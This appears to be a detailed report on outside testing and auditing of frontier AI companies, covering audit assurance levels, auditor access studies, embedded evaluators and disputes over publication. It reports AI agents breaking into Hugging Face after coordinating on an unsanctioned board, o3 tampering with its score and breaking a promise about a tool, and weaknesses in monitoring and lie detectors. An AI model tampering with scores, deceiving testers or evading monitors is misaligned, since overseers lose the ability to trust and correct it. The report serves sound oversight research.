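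For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%. It found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

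The 86% figure may overstate the share of serious problems that companies ignored, because a company that quietly repaired a fault, or announced the repair without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. The sample also leaves out findings that testers reported privately and never published, which companies may have handled better or worse. Casper co-wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper in favour of wider access, so it would help if a team with no position on the matter repeated the classification.

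The study does show that outsiders usually can't find out what happened to a finding. Companies could change this by publishing their responses. OpenAI says that before releasing its gpt-oss models, it asked outside experts to review how it estimated the worst that someone could do with them, then published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. A list like this would take a company a few hours to write for each test, and would show whether the 86% reflects neglect or just poor record-keeping.

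### False comfort or useful faults

Critics worry that tests like these make a model look safer than anyone knows it to be. A company can mention six outside testers in a system card, and few readers will find out that one had four days and another tested an earlier version. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about how a model behaves elsewhere from a test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title.

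AI companies argue that outsiders find things their own staff miss. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessments: checking the developer's tests, trying different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum regards them as a supplement to internal work, not a replacement. Results from outside tests support the companies' argument. METR caught o3 tampering with its score, and the UK institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that o3 would promise not to use a certain tool and then use it.

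Both views fit the evidence if one separates tests that find a fault from tests that don't. A working jailbreak demonstrates a fault, and it doesn't matter much who paid the tester or how many days she had. When testers find nothing, their funding and time do matter, and so does whether the model detected that it was being tested. The false comfort comes almost entirely from clean results. A system card that reports a clean result should therefore state how many hours the testers worked, which version they had, what access they got and whether the developer could veto their report.

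Even a long and honest test of this kind covers only the model. Weeks after METR published its report on Sol, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from the company's testing systems. An evaluator with a remote connection to one model could not have inspected those systems or questioned the staff who ran them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this gap in most outside testing so far.

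## From testing the model to auditing the company, 2025 to 2026

Testing a model before launch can't show whether staff are already using a more capable one, whether someone could steal the weights, or whether managers ignored a warning when they approved the release. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to argue that outsiders should examine the whole company, and METR tried this with four companies.

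Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing she tested but wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor tests the best-behaved model. The company may also run research versions, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.
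- The company changes the system after the test. It might loosen a filter or let the model use a new tool, while the model itself stays the same.
- Safe parts become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software lets it carry out a long series of actions.
- The company protects its product better than its secrets. If someone steals the weights, the limits on the public version no longer matter. Thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier AI companies.

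To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware matters because training a large model uses a lot of computing power. If a company can't explain how it used its computing power, it may have trained a model that no reviewer has seen.

In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) had already planned to assess each company regularly "as an entity", instead of assessing a single model. Regular assessments suit internal deployment better than assessments timed to a launch, because staff may use a model that the company never sells.

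### Checking whether a company keeps its promises

By May 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that describe how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Outsiders had little way of telling whether staff followed them, and sometimes a company's board didn't know either.

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that companies hire an outside reviewer to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati technology company, had already promised to commission such reviews. Homewood and colleagues list six questions a company would have to settle, and they suggest three levels of ambition for each.

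| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What can they see? | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, with staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
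| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific checks | Against a detailed list of checks |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with detailed results for the same groups |
| What if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of areas |
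| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR understand frontier AI but have less experience in those areas, and at the time none had carried out a compliance review. The paper therefore suggests pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation group.

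The specific checks are meant to settle arguments about vague promises. If a framework says that the safety case will remain accurate after release, two reviewers might disagree about whether the company has kept this promise, but they can easily agree on whether it has named two people to monitor the safety case, reviews threats every quarter, and holds a meeting after each release. A company could still pass all three checks with an inaccurate safety case. BAE Systems held handover meetings for the Nimrod's safety case while most of the hazards were unresolved.

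Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious approach in a first review. The minimalist approach would give a company useful practice but would give outsiders almost no assurance. The reviewer would see how the company intends to govern itself, not what its staff do. The company could keep the result to itself, whereas American counties at least learned whether their voting machines had passed. It would also choose the date of the review and would not have to change anything.

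Staff may also hold back during interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain if the next launch raises the company's value. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Boeing's experience with its designees suggests these measures would be needed.

Even a thorough compliance review checks only whether a company does what it promised, so a company that promises little can pass easily. Leveson made the same objection to software standards. To decide whether the promises are good enough, reviewers need a different kind of review, in which they question the company's reasoning.

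METR (2026) reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the argument about the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research. METR published its original review and an updated one, explained the differences between them, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along similar lines. Readers could therefore see how the reviewer's judgement had changed, which they usually can't do with a system card.

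### Four levels of assurance

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would address both questions. Outside experts would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against laws, industry standards and the company's own policies. They would need deep but secure access to confidential information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft and tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

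Auditors would give each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level measures how confident the auditor is in her conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could detect | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; anything the company hides |
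| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; interviews in several departments | Carelessness; a selective choice of favourable results | Problems in areas she didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
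| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also records that reveal tampering, inspection of hardware, and visits at short notice by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the system examined is the one people use. That confirmation would have addressed the complaint that the UK institute could not test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. An audit's conclusions would also lapse when the company made a change that undermined them.

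Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. If companies and funders invested soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. They considered an earlier METR review to be one of the first AAL-1 audits. It examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

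To keep auditors financially independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and make staff wait before moving between auditing and industry. But it would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit only at AAL-3 and above. The levels that auditors can reach now therefore still allow the company to pay its own auditor, the arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat. The proposal acknowledges that this arrangement has caused trouble elsewhere, and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

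They list four main obstacles to their plan:

- Audits could turn into box-ticking. Companies may work towards the criteria instead of towards safety, and written standards usually change over years while AI changes within months. The authors want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that the United States set up for accountants after the collapse of Enron.
- There are too few auditors. Many of the experts hold shares in AI companies. A small audit group may also refuse the riskiest work, because a developer with far more money could sue it over a bad report.
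- Some companies may not take part. A developer that sells nothing to businesses has little commercial reason to buy an audit, and outside assessment is less common in China.
- The higher levels need technology that doesn't exist yet. It is very hard to confirm that an auditor has seen everything, when someone could carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick.

Some of the authors also have an interest in the outcome. Brundage works for AVERI, an institute devoted to AI auditing, and others work for METR and Apollo Research. Their experience makes the practical advice more credible, but their organisations could gain work and influence if audits became normal. The levels also describe only what an auditor may see and don't ensure that she uses it, just as QinetiQ could have read the Nimrod reports but didn't.

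### METR's assessment of four companies

METR put part of this into practice in early 2026, when it examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May, describes the procedure:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought.
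2. It also supplied confidential information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments, but it did not need their approval.

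This gave METR more freedom than it had a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the report. It also covered models before any release, which a launch test does not. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. METR is judging its own work here, but few assessments had covered several rival companies at once.

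Companies could still influence the report by withdrawing. Any of them could have done so without METR disclosing it, as long as they left before approving the use of their confidential information. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that stayed may look better than the industry as a whole.

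METR also let companies remove or anonymise confidential details. It noted this only when it thought the removal mattered greatly to its conclusions, and said that nothing else removed was important to those conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR disclosed all this itself and said it made some of the choices because it needed good relations with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure. The four competitors probably would not all have taken part if the report had compared them, but without comparisons a customer couldn't use it to choose the safest.

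### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose their trade secrets. Grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, adds some intermediate information to a model's answers, such as the probability the model gave to each word. White-box access often includes the training data and internal documents as well as the weights.

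Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access by simulating audits. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. Then they varied three resources:

- Access began with the model's answers alone, then added the scores or probabilities behind them. After that it added the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and answer, starting with the one nearest the answer.
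- Data was the number of questions the auditor could ask, or of recorded conversations she could study.
- Compute was the size of the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks. One was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and A is the person's group. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

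In another task, the probe had to detect a cheating developer. For example, an auditor might ask how a lending model treats one applicant, and the company might send back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom the model treats differently. The remaining task was to detect when a language model was lying.

For the last two tasks, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen dishonest answer than to a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

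| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the average error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, with a large enough probe | Cut it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | 3,000 conversations instead of 100 added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035, with 3,000 conversations |

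Access to the model's internals did little for the fairness audit because the outputs already contained the information the auditor needed. The auditor's main problem is a small sample, and looking inside the model doesn't enlarge it. If a model approves about half of a group, an estimate of the approval rate from two people has a standard error of √(0.25/2), or about 0.35. With 50 people, the standard error falls to 0.07.

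By contrast, an auditor who saw only the final prediction could do no better than guess whether an answer had been manipulated, however many questions she asked. The manipulated answer was a real prediction for a different person. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the input helped, probably because it retained traces of whose data had gone in, but the probes were still far from reliable on average. The simulated developer passed on the genuine internal calculations for the other person. A real developer might fake those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer. An auditor who could run the model herself would avoid this trick.

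The researchers hoped to work out how much extra data a company could offer instead of revealing a model's internals. Extra data nearly made up for the missing access when the probes were detecting lies. Probes given 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, against 0.92 for probes given 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98. But the value of access varied between models. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule that gives auditors enough access to one model may give them too little for another.

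### When more access misleads

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Their training examples came from models that were told to deceive someone about whether a statement was true. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on new examples of this kind but 0.67 on other kinds. In one of these, a model faced with a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it would give under neutral conditions. There the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance.

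On that kind of lie, access to hidden layers made the results slightly worse, and more data often made them worse on unfamiliar lies in general. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes overfitted, learning details peculiar to their training examples. A hidden layer may contain signs that someone told the model to lie, and a probe can score very well by finding those signs without learning to recognise lying itself. An auditor looking for a new kind of deception would have no examples of it to train on, so she should not put much trust in a score like 0.99.

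These were small, simulated audits, and the numbers may not carry over to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs and learned from artificial data. The language models were large but came with conversations that other researchers had labelled as honest or not. The study's contour plots show the best of the 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probes look better than they would in a typical run. However, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

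The study also varied only access to models, so it did not test how much an auditor learns from interviews, incident reports or records of who approved a release, which are central to auditing a company. Its most useful lesson is to decide what an auditor is trying to find out before arguing about access. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This is a fair criticism of schemes that rank audits mainly by access, including the assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues do ask for adequate computing power, but they don't say how much each level needs.

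### How to let an auditor see secrets

Where an auditor does need confidential material, the company has to consider what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven risks:

- someone steals the model
- someone reconstructs its abilities from its answers
- someone tampers with it
- someone learns how to get around its safeguards
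- a reviewer exposes information by accident
- an attacker steals a reviewer's login details
- a reviewer's access continues after the work has ended

The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had Google's support. It compares these risks across six types of access, from asking the model questions to inspecting its internals and training data. It also applies the familiar security principles of giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if someone will eventually break in.

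Giving outside reviewers access creates a real security risk, but it is hard to measure. Homewood and colleagues cite Benaroch, who counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Nobody can estimate the risk of a single review from that count without knowing how many outsiders had access in those years.

Other industries already have ways to share secrets with reviewers. Banks and defence firms let auditors in, and companies planning a merger show each other confidential figures through "clean teams", whose members stay out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Suppose an AI company claims that its staff investigate every alert about an internal model. Using methods that Homewood, Brundage and their colleagues describe, a review might go like this:

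1. The company checks the auditor's background, and she signs a confidentiality agreement with penalties for a leak.
2. She gets an account that opens only the alert records and the investigations that followed, and that expires after ten working days.
3. She reads them on a company laptop in a room at its offices. An escort takes her in and out, and software records which files she opens.
4. She chooses a random sample of alerts and interviews the staff who handled them.
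5. A colleague with security expertise examines the monitoring system itself, so neither of them sees everything.
6. They take away their conclusions but not the records, and an arbitrator settles any dispute about what the public report must leave out.

The software in the third step protects the company but could weaken the audit. If managers can see which files the auditor opens, they can work out what she suspects and prepare their staff. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments that stop companies from observing or influencing tests. A third party could hold the record of the auditor's activity until the audit ends, much as an escrow company holds source code.

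An auditor can test the model itself inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The enclave hides the model's weights from the auditor and the test questions from the company, so the company can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

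Charnock and colleagues count the length of an evaluation as part of access, along with what the evaluator may see of the model and of its training and safety records. If a company opened every file but only for four days, the evaluator would have much less access than it seemed.

None of these methods reveals a file that the company withholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest choosing logs at random, comparing private documents with public ones, accounting for computing power, and giving employees a protected way to report omissions. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. Debra Bowen did the same in 2007, when she withdrew approval of InkaVote because its maker had failed to cooperate. A private auditor can only report the refusal, because she lacks Bowen's power to keep a voting machine out of an election.

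## Evaluators inside AI companies and the dispute over publication, July to December 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them on contract. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

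### Six days on site

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR argued that independent researchers should lead investigations of such incidents or review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR said these researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data to examine what in the training led the agents to misbehave.

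OpenAI's terms were narrower. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the company dictated them and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been hacking into systems unnoticed for two months. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a slightly longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the full two months, but in less depth than the investigators' 91-page report. The public therefore has to rely mostly on the company's account of the earlier weeks.

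Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had first planned for the researchers to spend two days on site. They spent six, over three visits. They had noticed gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have drawn their conclusions from a partial record.

Three people could not have read everything even in six days. At one minute per message, 70,000 messages would have taken them about 49 eight-hour days. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the messages, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. The IEEE standard calls for reviewers to test a shared tool before relying on it, but here the tool was itself under investigation.

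Wijk said the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and called it "very credulous". The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They could check any passage an agent flagged, but they would have had to do the reading themselves to find out what it had missed.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR had said in June that OpenAI's review of its report on Sol had not changed that report's tone.

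The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They said this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, which can benefit a company even if it requests no changes.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

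In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside his company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and that its evaluators would have "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

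None of these phrases specifies who decides what is confidential. An evaluator might control her conclusions and still be unable to publish the evidence for them. OpenAI published more detailed principles later that month. It wanted assessors to control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. However, the assessors and the company would agree on scope and access before testing, and the company could protect sensitive information. The company would also get time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

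Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its account relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. That right is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control". Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic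 could veto the first report written under Amodei's pledge.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms were less open in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

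### Why companies want control

The companies fear above all that evaluators' staff will take secrets to rivals. Someone who spends months reading a company's training data and the rules for scoring a model's answers will learn a lot about how it builds its models, and she will still know it after the review ends. Few groups can do this work, and the same ones often assess several competitors. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within two months. An evaluator might give away a method without meaning to, for example by asking one company why it doesn't use a technique that she saw at another. The company where she saw the technique would probably never find out.

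A confidentiality agreement helps only if the company can separate its secrets from the safety findings, which is often difficult. For example, an evaluator might find that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. To prove this, she may have to explain how the company scored the model's answers, and that scoring method might be the product of a year's research. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

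Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. A detailed report on a gap in a company's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, perhaps including a future model that came across the text. METR and Redwood found several such weaknesses in their summer pilot. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all those that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Security researchers usually give a software company time to repair a flaw before they publish it, so OpenAI's request for the same delay is ordinary. The risk of exploitation justifies a delay, but it is a weak reason for secrecy once the flaw is repaired.

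Reuters reported that two protections were under discussion. Company employees could watch the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely but could weaken the evaluation. Staff may speak less freely in front of observers, and the second measure would divide a small pool of experts among the companies and make it harder for anyone to notice that one company's safeguards are much worse than another's.

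### What evaluators asked for

In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter, asking for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

The argument for broad access is that the most important evidence may no longer be in the finished model. Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's.

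Control of findings matters because the company also controls evaluators' access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar reason to please the factories that hired them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

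Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak's and Balesni's accounts appear in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He understood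 this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It would not discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

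The three fired employees wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. They also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

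Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides might be partly right. An employee whose job is to explain an accident to investigators has to decide many times a day what he may tell them. He could break a rule in good faith while doing that job, or use the job as cover for sharing something he shouldn't.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. An engineer thinking of telling an assessor about a problem now knows that OpenAI dismissed its main contact with METR and, by his account, never told him what he had said wrong, so she would be safer saying nothing. OpenAI could reduce the fear of speaking to assessors without discussing the three cases by publishing what employees may tell them and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

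### The November agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested its models before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Duration | Access to staff and systems | Control of publication | Payment |
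|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Still under discussion in October | Reporting terms still under discussion in October; Anthropic reserves approval for firms new to it | Unclear |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Four months, with a team of six | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Apollo writes its conclusions; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Unclear |
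| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, how well monitors detect misbehaviour | Unclear | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR accepts no payment for risk assessments |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, with their chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
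| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire publishes some lessons; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

The METR agreement gives the evaluator the most freedom to choose what to look for. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments to find failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But the agreement covers only one run. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, Mother Jones reported. The scope of METR's second assessment was still under discussion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos*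 (2026).

Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than a review of it. Its researchers will help the company find and fix problems during training, which may well make the models safer. But thezvi thought it resembled contract work, and relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is strong evidence that it wants to stay independent, but it is still unusual for a reviewer to have a client that might one day buy it.

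Transluce published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee.

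Under Transluce's terms, its staff will be able to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about it. If they found that this model deceived its testers far more often than the public models did, readers of the report would not know. The committee would, because it gets the complete, unredacted findings, but this is a real safeguard only if the committee is willing to overrule the executives.

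Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, and METR takes none for any of its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, OpenAI chose all four groups and can decide whether to invite them back. It has told Transluce that it intends to allow a broader assessment in early 2027. That gives Transluce the time it needs for a better study, but it also means Transluce has future access to lose.

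### How Apollo could report bad news

Apollo will write two reports, one on whether training gives models a reason to subvert their controls, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stressed that it may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Its rules on redaction and employee statements determine how much that right is worth:

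- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo may not publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
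- Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches it, it has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

One of the claims that Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that staff kept using an internal coding agent for nine days while its monitoring software was not working. Nobody could then rule out that the agent did something wrong during those days, though the lapse would not prove that it did.

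**Apollo finds the gap in the records.** It asks for the monitoring logs, which fall within the agreed period, and sees that nine days are missing. It has established this independently and can publish its conclusion that the claim is unproven. OpenAI might still ask it to remove the dates, the name of the tool and the length of the gap, arguing that they would help an attacker. Apollo could report that it had removed details readers would need to judge how serious the problem was, but readers still wouldn't know how long the monitoring had failed.

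**OpenAI withholds the records.** According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it may do this for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo then asks OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and say that it can't support the claim about internal use, but it can't say that anyone told it about a monitoring failure.

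The engineer is not on the authorised list, so Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can discuss the matter properly with her. After the October dismissals, she may decide that this is too risky. If she stays silent, Apollo will not know there is anything to ask about, and its report will contain no sign of the problem.

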